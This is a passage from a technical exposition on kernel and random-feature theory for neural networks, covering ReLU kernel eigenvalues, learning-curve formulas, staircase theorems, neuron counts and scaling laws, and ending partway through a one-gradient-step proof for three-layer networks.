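The norm is infinite if f has a nonzero coefficient on an eigenfunction with eigenvalue zero. The right-hand side also equals ⟨f,T⁻¹f⟩, which determines the number of examples in the standard kernel bound. Nichani and colleagues compare that bound with their own.

The kernel norm measures how large the network's output weights must be. Suppose a function a(v) assigns an output weight to every possible neuron, so that the network computes f(x) = E_v[a(v)σ(v·x)]. Many choices of a(v) can give the same f, and Chen and colleagues use the fact that ‖f‖_K² is the smallest value of E_v[a(v)²] among them. For an eigenfunction φ with eigenvalue μ, the two-step form gives φ = Tφ/μ, so the weights c(v)/μ produce φ. Their average square is E_v[c(v)²]/μ² = ⟨φ,Tφ⟩/μ² = 1/μ, which equals ‖φ‖_K². A small eigenvalue means that the neurons correlate weakly with φ, so the network needs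 large weights that mostly cancel each other.

### ReLU neurons on a circle

All of this can be worked out by hand in two dimensions. Let x be the unit vector at angle θ and v the unit vector at angle α, with both angles uniform. Then v·x = cos(θ−α), and two inputs an angle δ apart have the kernel

K = (sin δ + (π−δ) cos δ)/4π.

This is half the ReLU kernel for Gaussian weights, because a Gaussian v in the plane has an average squared length of 2. Since K depends only on δ, rotating f by some angle rotates Tf by the same angle, so the eigenfunctions of T are cos kθ and sin kθ.

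In the first step, the neuron at angle α has the correlation b_k cos kα with the function cos kθ, where

b_k = (1/2π) ∫ cos t cos kt dt, with t running from −π/2 to π/2.

The integral covers only half the circle because the neuron outputs zero on the other half. The second step multiplies by b_k again, giving b_k² cos kθ, so the eigenvalue is μ_k = b_k².

| Frequency k | b_k | Eigenvalue μ_k | ‖cos kθ‖_K² |
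|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/π | 0.101 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.0625 | 8 |
| 2 | 1/3π | 0.0113 | 44 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| 4 | −1/15π | 0.00045 | 1,110 |

The eigenvalue μ_k is 1/(π²(k²−1)²) for every even k and zero for every odd k from 3 up. We can check the eigenvalues with the sum rule, by which they must add up to E[K(x,x)] = 0.25. Frequency 0 has one eigenfunction and every other frequency has two, so the frequencies in the table contribute 0.2497 of that total.

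Now apply T to f = cos θ + cos 3θ + cos 4θ, whose three parts have equal size:

Tf = 0.0625 cos θ + 0.00045 cos 4θ.

The cos 3θ term vanishes, although its frequency is lower than that of cos 4θ. The cos 4θ term is 1/139 the size of the cos θ term, so Tf is 99.995% cos θ by squared length. Since cos θ is the first coordinate of x, Tf is almost a linear function of x.

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, tried to fit cos 3θ with 2,000 frozen random ReLU neurons, training only the output weights on 51 points. The network matched all 51 points but was badly wrong between them. If the points are equally spaced, the network can fit them using cos 48θ and cos 54θ, which equal cos 3θ at every point and which it can represent because their frequencies are even. The corresponding eigenvalue of H/n is μ_48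 + μ_54 plus smaller terms, or about 3×10⁻⁸, while T has an eigenvalue of zero for cos 3θ. With 50 equally spaced points, the frequencies that match 3 are 47, 53, 97 and so on, which are all odd, so this kind of network could not fit even the training points.

### The sphere in d dimensions

Spherical harmonics take the place of waves when the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions. T still commutes with rotations. Rotating any single harmonic of degree k in all possible ways produces functions that span all the harmonics of degree k, so T must multiply all of them by the same factor μ_k. The Funk–Hecke formula, which *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2024) applies to a related kernel, reduces this factor to a one-dimensional average:

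μ_k = E[K(t)P_k(t)].

Here t is one coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere, K(t) is the kernel at cosine t, and P_k is again the Gegenbauer polynomial with P_k(1) = 1. As on the circle, we first correlate a harmonic with each neuron. For neurons with unit-length directions, a harmonic Y of degree k has correlation s_kY(v) with neuron v, where s_k = E[σ(t)P_k(t)]. The eigenvalue is therefore s_k², in place of b_k².

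When d is large, the sum rule gives the approximate size of μ_k without any integrals. By the Hermite rule, the kernel for v ~ N(0,I) is Σ_k a_k²ρ^k. The term a_k²ρ^k contributes a_k² to K(x,x). In high dimension, nearly all of that contribution goes to the harmonics of degree k, of which there are about d^k/k!. They share it equally, so

μ_k ≈ a_k² k!/d^k.

Liang and Tran-Bach give the exact formula. Its leading term replaces d^k with d(d+2)…(d+2k−2), and the other terms are smaller contributions from a_{k+2}², a_{k+4}² and so on. The eigenvalues for ReLU and d = 100 are as follows.

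| Degree | Number of functions | Eigenvalue of each | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.16 | 32% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.0025 | 50% |
| 2 | 5,049 | 1.6×10⁻⁵ | 16% |
| 3 | 171,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4,416,225 | 1.5×10⁻⁹ | 1.3% |

The quadratic functions together have a third of the linear functions' share, but there are so many of them that each has an eigenvalue 160 times smaller than a linear function's. The eigenvalue falls by another factor of about 10,000 from degree 2 to degree 4. Most of this decline occurs because there are more functions at higher degrees, so it would happen with almost any activation function.

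A kernel matrix can be a misleading guide to the operator's eigenvalues. With n = 1,000 examples, the eigenvalues of H/n add up to 0.5, because every diagonal entry of H is 0.5. One of them is near 0.16, and the next 100 average a little over 0.0025. This leaves an average of about 9×10⁻⁵ for the other 899, more than five times the operator's eigenvalue for quadratic functions. A sample of 1,000 points is too small to distinguish 5,049 quadratic functions, so their contributions combine into fewer, larger eigenvalues.

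### ReLU's missing odd degrees

ReLU without offsets has eigenvalue zero at every odd degree from 3 up, on the sphere as on the circle. As before, ReLU is the sum of z/2 and |z|/2. The linear part of the neuron is uncorrelated with any harmonic Y of odd degree at least 3, because harmonics of different degrees are orthogonal. The other part, |v·x|/2, has the same value at x and −x, while Y changes sign, so their product also averages to zero. Therefore c(v) = 0 for every v.

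Because the argument holds for each neuron separately, it does not depend on how the directions are distributed. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that even infinitely many neurons with varying directions cannot approximate a function with such components. Training the inner weights therefore does not help a two-layer ReLU network without offsets, because it computes a linear function plus an even one whatever its weights. The tangent kernel has the same gap in the lazy regime. *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* expands the inner-layer part of that kernel as ρ/4 + ρ²/2π plus higher even powers, so this part has no cubic term either.

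The missing degrees differ between activation functions. A step function is a constant plus an odd function, so it has no even degrees from 2 up. On the circle, the operator for step neurons has eigenvalues ¼ at frequency 0 and 1/(π²k²) at odd k. It maps the same f = cos θ + cos 3θ + cos 4θ to 0.101 cos θ + 0.0113 cos 3θ. This removes the cos 4θ term, whereas the ReLU operator removes cos 3θ.

A random offset b inside the neuron removes the zeros, because |v·x + b| is no longer an even function of x. For the Gaussian offset with β = ½ discussed earlier, the ReLU kernel has a ρ³ coefficient of about 0.0026. At d = 100, that gives cubic functions an eigenvalue of about 1.5×10⁻⁸. The eigenvalue for quadratic functions is now about 4.5×10⁻⁶, 300 times larger, so cubic functions remain much harder to learn.

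Holzmüller and Schölpple find that a second random layer also fills the gaps if the activation function is neither even nor odd. Offsets that start at zero have no effect on the random feature kernel, but they change the tangent kernel because training updates them. Basri and colleagues show that with such offsets, odd frequencies can be learned at a rate similar to even ones.

### How smoothness sets the decay

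For a fixed dimension, the smoothness of σ determines how quickly the eigenvalues shrink at high degree. Let s again be the order of the first derivative of σ that jumps at zero. Translated to the unit sphere in d dimensions, the result of Holzmüller and Schölpple is that the nonzero eigenvalues fall off as

μ_k ~ k^{−(d+2s)}.

On the circle (d = 2), this gives k⁻² for the step function and k⁻⁴ for ReLU, matching the exact formulas. For GELU and tanh, whose s is infinite, the eigenvalues shrink faster than any power of k.

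The tangent kernel involves the derivative of σ, which is less smooth than σ, so its eigenvalues fall more slowly than those of the random feature kernel. For ReLU on the circle they decay as k⁻². In lazy training the time to learn an eigenfunction is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue, so Basri and colleagues predicted that learning frequency k should take time proportional to k². They measured exponents of 2.15 for a shallow network without offsets, which could learn only the even frequencies, and 1.94 for one with offsets. Two deep networks, which the proof did not cover, also gave exponents close to 2 (1.94 and 2.11).

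Smoothness matters much less in high dimension. If all the eigenvalues are put in decreasing order, including repeats, then the j-th one decays as

μ_j ~ j^{−1−(2s+1)/(d−1)},

since there are about k^{d−1} harmonics of degree up to k. For ReLU the exponent is −4 on the circle and −1.03 in 100 dimensions. The step function has −1.01 in 100 dimensions, and the cube of ReLU, with s = 3, has only −1.07. Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound of almost the same form for powers of ReLU with random offsets, on bounded regions instead of spheres. If σ is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point, their bound improves to e^{−c·j^{1/d}} for some constant c. That is very fast decay for d = 1. For d = 100, however, j^{1/d} is still only 1.15 at j = 1,000,000, so the bound has hardly begun to fall.

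The decay also limits how accurate a finite network can be. Chen and colleagues show that with m frozen neurons, however chosen, the worst squared error over functions of kernel norm at most 1 is at least μ_{m+1}. A slowly decaying spectrum therefore requires many neurons as well as many examples.

### The same neurons with different data

The eigenfunctions depend on both the kernel and the data distribution. For example, suppose the ReLU neurons stay on the whole circle but the data fill only the half with θ between 0 and π, so that no input has its opposite in the data. Any function on this half can be extended to an even function on the whole circle by copying its values to the opposite points, and ReLU neurons can approximate every even function. The operator therefore has no zero eigenvalues, and cos 3θ is learnable, although it may be hard to learn. More generally, the zero eigenvalues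 at odd degrees come from the data's symmetry under x → −x. Raw images do not have this symmetry because their pixel values are never negative.

Uneven density also distorts the eigenfunctions. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) studies the tangent kernel on the circle when the density p is constant on each of several arcs. The eigenfunctions are still cosines on each arc, but their local frequency is proportional to √p. This is because the operator multiplies a wave of frequency ω by roughly p/ω² on an arc with density p, and this factor must be the same on every arc for the function to be an eigenfunction. Where the density is a quarter as high, an eigenfunction oscillates half as fast. The eigenvalue for a given frequency is also a quarter as large there, so a pattern of that frequency takes four times as long to learn. For the random feature kernel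 of ReLU, whose eigenvalues fall as ω⁻⁴, the local frequency should, by the same argument, be proportional to the fourth root of p.

In high dimension, a more common kind of unevenness is that the data vary much more in some directions than in others. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, propose a formula for this case. Let γ_1, γ_2, … be the variances of the data along its principal directions, which are the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix, and let z_i be the coordinate along direction i divided by its standard deviation. The approximate eigenfunctions are products of normalized Hermite polynomials in the z_i. If the variances add up to 1, a product of degree k has the eigenvalue

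μ ≈ k! a_k² × (γ_i, once for each degree in z_i).

For instance, h_2(z_1)h_1(z_2) has 3! a_3² γ_1²γ_2. Setting every γ_i to 1/d recovers a_k²k!/d^k.

When variances are uneven, a quadratic function can have a larger eigenvalue than a linear one. Suppose d = 100, one direction has 20% of the total variance, and the other 99 share the rest equally. For ReLU, the formula gives the linear function z_1 an eigenvalue of 0.05 and every other z_i about 0.002. The quadratic function h_2(z_1) has an eigenvalue of 2 × 0.0796 × 0.2² ≈ 0.0064, about three times that of a linear function of a low-variance direction. If all variances were equal, its eigenvalue would be about 160 times smaller than that of any linear function.

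### Spectra on real images

Karkada and colleagues prove their formula for Gaussian data in two limits, when a Gaussian kernel is very wide compared with the data and when the coefficients k!a_k² fall very quickly with k. They also cite independent work from the same year by Wortsman and Loureiro, who prove upper and lower bounds on the eigenvalues that agree with the formula.

The eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel in one dimension are known exactly, so we can use them to check how wide the kernel must be for the formula to be accurate. Let t be the variance of the data divided by the squared width of the kernel. The formula predicts that each eigenvalue is t times the one before, while the exact ratio is 2t/(1 + 2t + √(1+4t)). At t = 0.01 the exact ratio is 0.0098, so the formula is off by 2%. At t = 0.1 the exact ratio is 0.084. At t = 1 it is 0.38, while the formula predicts no decay.

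Images are not Gaussian, so whether the formula applies to them has to be tested. Karkada and colleagues computed eigenvalues and eigenvectors of kernel matrices for four combinations of kernel and image dataset, and both closely matched predictions that used only the covariance matrix of the pixels. They also predicted learning curves on the image datasets CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet without building a kernel matrix, using standard formulas that convert eigenvalues into test error.

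The agreement got worse in three situations. The first was when the kernel was too narrow, as in the calculation above. The second was when the lengths of the data vectors varied a lot and the kernel was not smooth at x = x′, as with the ReLU tangent kernel. For Gaussian data, the relative variance of the squared length is 2/d_eff, where d_eff = (Σγ_i)²/Σγ_i² counts the directions that carry substantial variance. In the example with one strong direction, d_eff is only about 22, so the standard deviation of the squared length is about 30% of its mean. The third was when the data were too simple. Agreement declined from CIFAR to SVHN to the handwritten digits of MNIST to tabular data, as the individual coordinates became less Gaussian.

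The same eigenvalues are also related to training time in networks that learn features. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks on single Hermite polynomials of Gaussian data and of CIFAR-5m images, and measured the training time needed to reduce the squared error to 0.1. This time scaled as μ^{−1/2}, where μ is the eigenvalue, so a function with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took about 10 times as long to learn, whereas in lazy training it would take 100 times as long.

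## What a network with frozen random neurons can learn

If training changes only the output weights, the eigenvalues of T determine how quickly the network learns each part of the target. Suppose at first that data and neurons are both unlimited, so the network computes f_t(x) = E_v[a_t(v)σ(v·x)] at training time t, with all output weights starting at zero. Gradient descent with small steps on ½‖f_t − f*‖² changes the output weight of neuron v at a rate equal to the average product of σ(v·x) and the current error f* − f_t. This average is the correlation c(v) from the two-step form of T, computed for f* − f_t, so the network's output changes as

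df_t/dt = T(f* − f_t).

In the eigenfunction basis this splits into a separate equation for each component. If f*_i is the target's coefficient on φ_i, the network's coefficient at time t is

(1 − e^{−μ_i t}) f*_i,

where t is the number of steps times the step size. The network has learned 63% of a component by t = 1/μ_i. For ReLU neurons and uniform data in 100 dimensions, that is t = 400 for a linear function, about 64,000 for a quadratic one and almost 700 million for a quartic one. Components with eigenvalue zero, such as the cubic ones for ReLU without offsets, never change.

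A ridge penalty filters the components in much the same way. Minimising ‖f − f*‖² + κ‖f‖_K² means minimising (f_i − f*_i)² + κf_i²/μ_i separately for each i, and the solution is

f_i = μ_i/(μ_i + κ) · f*_i.

Stopping training at time t = 1/κ has nearly the same effect as the penalty on components with small eigenvalues. If μ_i = κ/10, the network learns 9.5% of the component with early stopping and 9.1% with the penalty. The two methods differ more for large eigenvalues. If μ_i = 10κ, early stopping leaves almost no error in the coefficient, while the penalty leaves 9%.

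### Learning curves for n examples

With only n examples, kernel regression behaves on average as if it had unlimited data and a larger penalty. Its average coefficient on φ_i is L_i f*_i, where

L_i = μ_i/(μ_i + κ), and κ solves Σ_i L_i + λ/κ = n.

Here λ is the penalty actually used in training, and κ is positive even when λ = 0. The test error, averaged over training sets, is

E = [n/(n − Σ_i L_i²)] · (Σ_i (1 − L_i)² f*_i² + ε²),

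where ε² is the variance of the label noise, which is also present in the test labels.

In *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) derived an equivalent formula for noiseless labels, both by tracking how a single extra example changes the solution and by using the replica method from statistical physics. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) gave a simpler derivation in *The Eigenlearning Framework* and wrote the result in the form above. They call L_i the learnability of φ_i, and they trace the formula back to Peter Sollich's work on Gaussian processes around 2001.

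When λ = 0, the L_i add up to n for any training set with an invertible kernel matrix H. When the target is the eigenfunction φ_i, the prediction is Σ_jl K(x,x_j)(H⁻¹)_jl φ_i(x_l), and its overlap with φ_i is Σ_jl μ_iφ_i(x_j)(H⁻¹)_jl φ_i(x_l). By Mercer's theorem, summing μ_iφ_i(x_j)φ_i(x_l) over i gives H_jl, so the overlaps add up to the trace of H⁻¹H, which is n. Each example therefore adds one unit of learnability, divided among the eigenfunctions, and raising one eigenvalue can only reduce the learnability of the others. With a positive penalty, the total is less than n.

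The value of κ comes mainly from components that the sample is too small to learn. If λ = 0 and κ is far above their eigenvalues, those components together contribute (sum of their eigenvalues)/κ to the total of n. Solving for κ gives

κ ≈ (sum of the unlearned eigenvalues)/(n − number of functions learned).

The high-degree terms act like an added penalty, as Liang and Tran-Bach found for the kernel matrix. This is why kernel regression can fit every training label exactly and still predict well in high dimension.

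The rule for the total is exact, but the formulas for L_i and E rest on an approximation. Simon and colleagues replace each eigenfunction's values at the training points with independent Gaussian variables of the same variance. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) prove a result of the same kind in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*. Under conditions that hold for uniform data on a high-dimensional sphere, they show that kernel regression on n examples is close to kernel regression with unlimited data and a larger penalty.

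### ReLU neurons in 100 dimensions

For ReLU and uniform data on the unit sphere with d = 100, the linear functions have eigenvalue 0.0025 and the 5,049 quadratic ones have 1.568×10⁻⁵. The eigenvalues of degree 4 and above add up to 0.0109. With n = 1,000 and no penalty, the equation for κ is approximately

1 + 100 · 0.0025/(0.0025 + κ) + 5,049 · 1.568×10⁻⁵/(1.568×10⁻⁵ + κ) + 0.0109/κ = 1,000.

The solution is κ = 8.63×10⁻⁵, so the network learns 96.7% of the linear part and 15.4% of the quadratic part. The table shows the same calculation for other sample sizes. Its last two columns give the test error for noiseless quadratic and quartic targets with ‖f*‖² = 1, so always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

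| Examples n | κ | Linear part learned | Quadratic part learned | Error, quadratic target | Error, quartic target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0×10⁻³ | 55% | 0.8% | 1.44 | 1.46 |
| 1,000 | 8.6×10⁻⁵ | 96.7% | 15.4% | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| 5,000 | 7.4×10⁻⁶ | 99.7% | 67.9% | 0.20 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 2.0×10⁻⁶ | 99.9% | 88.7% | 0.022 | 1.68 |
| 50,000 | 2.4×10⁻⁷ | 99.99% | 98.5% | 0.0003 | 1.10 |

At n = 1,000, the quadratic functions receive 776 of the 1,000 units of learnability and the linear functions only 97, but there are so many quadratic functions that each gets only 0.154 units. The network therefore learns about 15% of each quadratic coefficient. The missing 85% would by itself leave 0.85², or 72%, of the squared error, but the prefactor n/(n − ΣL_i²) raises this to 91%, so the error falls by only 9%.

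On the quartic target, the network does worse than always predicting zero at every sample size in the table. These samples are too small to distinguish quartic functions from lower-degree ones, so the network fits some of the quartic variation with linear and quadratic functions that are not in the target. The prefactor measures this error, which label noise also causes. The error is largest near n = 5,000, where there are about as many examples as quadratic functions. A positive penalty λ reduces it.

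How much more data helps depends on how long the network has trained. Simon and colleagues relate stopping early, at training time t on n examples, to a penalty λ = n/t. For kernels whose eigenvalues follow a power law, they find that κ is about 1/t early in training and later levels off at the value set by the sample. If this also holds roughly in the example with n = 1,000, the change comes at about t = 1/κ = 12,000. More data would hardly help before then, and more training would hardly help afterwards. They propose this to explain the deep bootstrap, the observation that a network's test error early in training barely depends on the number of training examples. In their experiment with kernel regression on handwritten digits, the change came at about the predicted time.

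### Staircase theorems

The learning curves become a staircase as d grows, because the eigenvalues of successive degrees differ by a factor of about d. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that learning degree k takes about d^k examples, and they also give the error between these thresholds. If n lies between d^{ℓ+δ} and d^{ℓ+1−δ} for an integer ℓ and a small δ > 0, the test error of kernel regression approaches the squared length of the part of f* with degree above ℓ, provided the kernel's eigenvalues are large enough at every degree up to ℓ. The lower bound on the error requires no condition on the eigenvalues, and it also applies to methods that minimise a different loss with the same kernel norm penalty.

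The theorem applies to each target separately. Many older results instead bound the error for the worst function in a class, which does not show how well kernel regression performs on a particular function. The penalty can be arbitrarily small, so in the limit, a network that fits the training labels exactly performs as well as any other method using the kernel.

The degree that the network can learn also rises in steps with the number of neurons. Ghorbani and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and between d^{ℓ+δ} and d^{ℓ+1−δ} random neurons, the network fits the part of f* up to degree ℓ and no more. The lazy-training model with the same number of neurons reaches degree ℓ + 1, because it has d adjustable parameters per neuron. With equal numbers of parameters, the two models reach the same degree.

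When examples and neurons are both limited, the smaller number limits what the network can learn. Mei and colleagues prove this for inputs on the sphere and for inputs whose coordinates are all ±1, provided that n and m differ by a factor of at least a small power of d. They ran an experiment at d = 50 with the activation function max(0, z − 0.5), because a network with the unshifted ReLU can't learn the odd degrees from 3 up. The target had 40% of its squared length in degree 1, 40% in degree 2 and 10% each in degrees 3 and 4. The test error peaked where n and m were about equal, and it stayed clearly above zero even with about d³ = 125,000 of each.

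Powers of d are only a rough guide at realistic sizes. By the learning-curve formula, plain ReLU at d = 100 learns half of the linear part with about 90 examples, half of the quadratic part with 3,300 and half of the quartic part with 5.2 million. For comparison, d, d² and d⁴ are 100, 10,000 and 100 million. Most of the difference at degree 4 comes from the factor 1/k!, which the theorems leave out.

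### Targets with simple structure

The function x_1³ − 3x_1 depends on one coordinate, but kernel regression with a rotation-invariant kernel still needs about d³ examples to learn it. A counting argument shows why depending on one coordinate does not help. We choose any m functions before seeing the target, then project the N_k orthonormal harmonics of degree k onto the set of all weighted sums of those functions. The squared lengths of the projections add up to at most m, so their average is at most m/N_k.

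If the target is a degree-k harmonic that depends only on w·x, with the direction w drawn at random, the m functions can again capture at most m/N_k of its squared length on average, because averaging over w weights all harmonics of degree k equally. At d = 100, 10,000 fixed neurons capture at most 0.23% of a degree-4 target on average, whatever their activation function. Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of the n functions K(x_i,x), so the same bound applies with n in place of m.

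A single neuron, f*(x) = σ(w·x), is another target with simple structure. In the staircase theorems, the remaining error for such a target is the sum of a_k² over the degrees k not yet learned. For a ReLU neuron with weights of length one, this error is 18% of the target's squared length after the network learns the linear part and 2.3% after it learns the quadratic part. Random features can approximate one ReLU neuron fairly well with a little more than d² examples, but they need far more to reach high accuracy. Ghorbani and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for suitable activation functions, gradient descent on the weights of one neuron learns such a target with about d log d examples.

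Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir proved a stronger-looking lower bound for a single ReLU neuron in 2019. As Ghorbani and colleagues describe it, if the number of random neurons and the size of their output weights are both at most e^{cd} for a certain constant c, there is a ReLU neuron that the random neurons cannot approximate to within some constant error. This is consistent with the staircase theorems because Yehudai and Shamir choose the target neuron after seeing the random features, and its weights grow polynomially with d, so a constant error is tiny compared with its output. For a target neuron with weights of length one, polynomially many random neurons reach any fixed accuracy, though the degree of the polynomial rises as the required error falls.

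To learn parity, kernel regression with a rotation-invariant kernel needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For an odd number d of inputs, each equal to ±1, Simon and colleagues derive a test error of at least (1 − n/2^{d−1})² after training on n examples. At d = 31, reducing the error to 0.25 takes more than 500 million examples.

These limits apply when the neurons' directions are chosen independently of the target. Ghorbani and colleagues tried to learn the sum of x_i³ − 3x_i over all coordinates, in d = 30 and d = 50 dimensions. The lazy-training model with random directions did no better than a constant prediction. They then pointed each neuron along a randomly chosen coordinate axis and again trained only the output weights. The error fell far below that of a constant prediction, but choosing those directions required knowing the form of the target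 in advance.

### How many neurons are enough

Estimates of the necessary number of neurons range from about √n to more than n, partly because they use different standards of success. Rahimi and Recht's early analysis required on the order of n neurons for a test error of order 1/√n above the noise. Alessandro Rudi and Lorenzo Rosasco reduced this to √n log n in 2016 for targets with finite kernel norm. *Random Features for Operator-Valued Kernels* (Nguyen and Mücke, 2026) credits Samuel Lanthaler and Nicholas Nelsen with removing the logarithm in 2023.

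These results concern ridge regression, but Nguyen and Mücke prove that √n log n neurons are also enough for gradient descent with early stopping and its accelerated versions, including for some targets with infinite kernel norm. Their analysis suggests using more neurons than training steps. For a million examples, √n log n is about 14,000 neurons if the unknown constant is 1. Storing their outputs on all the examples takes about 14 billion numbers, compared with a trillion for the full kernel matrix.

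Mei and colleagues, by contrast, find that a network needs somewhat more than n neurons to match kernel regression. They explain that the √n result applies to a fixed dimension d and the worst target with a given kernel norm, and ignores constant factors. They let d grow with n and m, and give the error for each target, including constants.

The error bound behind the √n result has the form C‖f*‖_K²/√n, where C may depend on d. In the example with d = 100, a quadratic function of length one has ‖f*‖_K² = 1/μ ≈ 64,000. Even if C = 1, n must exceed 4 billion before the bound falls below 1, which is the error of always predicting zero. By the learning-curve formula, 50,000 examples are enough to reduce the error to 0.0003. The √n result is therefore useful mainly for targets with small kernel norm, which in high dimension means targets dominated by the lowest degrees.

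Leonardo Defilippis, Bruno Loureiro and Theodor Misiakiewicz derived formulas in 2024 for any number of examples and neurons. Write S(κ) for Σ_i μ_i/(μ_i + κ). In the notation used here, κ and a second unknown γ solve

S(κ) + λ/γ = n and S(κ) + mγ/κ = m.

As m goes to infinity, the second equation gives γ = κ, and the first becomes the equation for kernel regression. Without a penalty, S(κ) equals the smaller of n and m, which agrees with Mei and colleagues. The test error follows from κ, γ and the target's coefficients. Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz calculated the exact limits in the same year for n and m that both grow as powers of d.

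Having only n neurons can leave more error than having only n examples. At d = 100, the equations give L_i = 88.7% for the quadratic part with either 10,000 ReLU neurons and unlimited data or 10,000 examples and unlimited neurons. In the first case, least squares is an orthogonal projection onto what the neurons can represent, so the remaining squared error is 1 − L_i, or 11%. In the second case, it is only 2%.

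Laguerre uses such formulas to study forecasts of stock returns, where predictors rarely explain more than 5% of the variance. The analysis gives a minimum penalty below which a random feature model cannot beat a forecast of zero, however strong the signal. Its assumptions cover Gaussian features but not features on a sphere.

Using the training inputs to choose the neurons can reduce the number required. Ma and colleagues draw each neuron with probability proportional to its leverage score, which is high when few other neurons produce a similar pattern of outputs on those inputs. If the j-th eigenvalue decays as j^{−t}, the number of neurons their bound requires for error ε falls from about 1/ε to about (1/ε)^{1/t}, ignoring logarithmic factors. For uniform data on a sphere, all directions have the same leverage by symmetry, so the method is the same as ordinary random sampling. It can help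 when the data vary much more in some directions than in others.

### Power-law eigenvalues and scaling laws

According to Simon and colleagues, real data often produce eigenvalues that fall roughly as a power law, μ_j ~ j^{−β}, rather than in the widely separated levels of the uniform sphere, so test error falls smoothly. Suppose the target's squared coefficients are f*_j² ~ j^{−1−sβ}, where a larger s means that more of the target lies in the first few components. By time t, gradient descent has learned the components with μ_j above about 1/t, meaning those with j below t^{1/β}. The squared coefficients of the unlearned components add up to about t^{−s}. A network that can represent only the first m components has a further error of m^{−sβ}, which longer training cannot remove.

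Bordelon and colleagues find that, with n noiseless examples and no penalty, the error falls as n^{−sβ} when s is below 2 and as n^{−2β} when s is larger. When s is below 2, the error comes mainly from components beyond about the n-th. For larger s, it comes mainly from components that the network has mostly learned but still shrinks by a factor of μ_i/(μ_i + κ). Since κ falls as n^{−β}, the squared error from this shrinkage falls as n^{−2β}.

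*Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends this analysis to stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few new examples at each step. These small batches add noise, whose effect fades as training continues, so the error depends on the step size as well as the eigenvalues. For s = 1 and β = 2, the error above the label noise falls as D^{−1/2} with D examples and the best constant step size. If the step size stays constant for most of training and is reduced near the end, the error falls as D^{−2/3}, apart from a logarithmic factor. Ten times as much data then cuts this part of the error by a factor of about 4.6 instead of 3.2.

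Li and colleagues also used their formula to fit and predict the training curves of language models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters. The results support the general form of the curve, but they don't show that these models behave like networks with frozen neurons, because Li and colleagues did not compute the exponents from a kernel of the language models.

### Tests on real data

Most tests of the learning-curve formula use the tangent kernel instead of the random feature kernel. The same formula applies to both, but with different eigenvalues. Bordelon and colleagues took 8,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and treated them as the entire data distribution. They computed the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients from all 8,000 images, then predicted the average error of a model trained on some of them. The errors of kernel regression with a three-layer tangent kernel and of a neural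 network both closely matched the predicted curve. The calculation also used the labels of the test images, so it tests the theory but does not forecast performance on unseen labels.

Simon and colleagues ran similar tests on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Using eigenvalues estimated from a large sample, their predictions agreed well with both kernel regression and networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons. In one experiment, the agreement remained good even for networks only 20 neurons wide. They didn't test larger datasets or kernels designed for images, partly because of the computation required. They cite work from 2022 in which closely related formulas matched kernel regression on CIFAR-100 with tangent kernels from ResNets, a common type of image network.

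## Why one gradient step computes the operator applied to the target

If the target is a cubic function of one hidden feature, kernel regression has to learn the linear, quadratic and cubic parts as if they were unrelated. Nichani and colleagues prove that a three-layer network can instead find the hidden feature with a single gradient step and then fit a curve in that one variable. They presented the theorem at NeurIPS 2023 and tightened it in an April 2025 revision.

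### The network and its two training stages

The network has the three-layer form introduced earlier,

f(x) = (1/M) Σ_j a_jσ₁(w_j·h(x) + b_j), with h(x) = (σ(v_1·x), …, σ(v_m·x)).

The m random directions v_i stay fixed during training. Each of the M middle ReLU neurons starts with zero weights w_j and a random sign as its output weight a_j. Its offset b_j is a standard Gaussian number that also stays fixed. The offsets can't all be zero, because then every middle neuron would start at the kink of ReLU, where the derivative is undefined.

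Since w_j = 0, the untrained network outputs the same number for every input, the average of a_j max(0,b_j). The random signs a_j keep this number small, with a standard deviation of about 0.007 for 10,000 middle neurons, and we treat it as zero in the proof. Fu, Nichani and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features with Three-Layer Networks*, make it exactly zero by giving each middle neuron a twin with the same starting weights and offset but the opposite a_j.

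Training has two stages, each with its own n examples. In stage one, one gradient step updates the middle weights w_j. In stage two, w_j stay fixed while gradient descent fits the output weights a_j, with a penalty on the size of a_j.

### The gradient step

Let y_i = f*(x_i) be the labels and L = (1/n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)² the training error in stage one. By the chain rule, the output changes with w_j at the rate

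∂f(x)/∂w_j = (a_j/M) σ₁′(w_j·h(x) + b_j) h(x).

At the start w_j = 0, so the ReLU derivative is just σ₁′(b_j). It equals 1 if b_j is positive and 0 if b_j is negative, whatever the input. Neurons with negative offsets therefore never move, and they output zero throughout training. About half the middle layer drops out in this way. For the other half, the active neurons,

∂L/∂w_j = (2/n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)(a_j/M) h(x_i) = −(2a_j/M) · (1/n) Σ_i y_i h(x_i),

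where the last step uses f(x_i) = 0. Gradient descent subtracts this vector, times a step size, from w_j = 0. If we write the step size as ηM/(2m), the new weights are

w_j = a_j (η/m) · (1/n) Σ_i y_i h(x_i).

Apart from the sign a_j, this is the same vector for every active neuron. When a new input x arrives, each active neuron therefore receives the same number up to sign:

w_j·h(x) = a_j η φ(x), with φ(x) = (1/n) Σ_i y_i [h(x_i)·h(x)/m].

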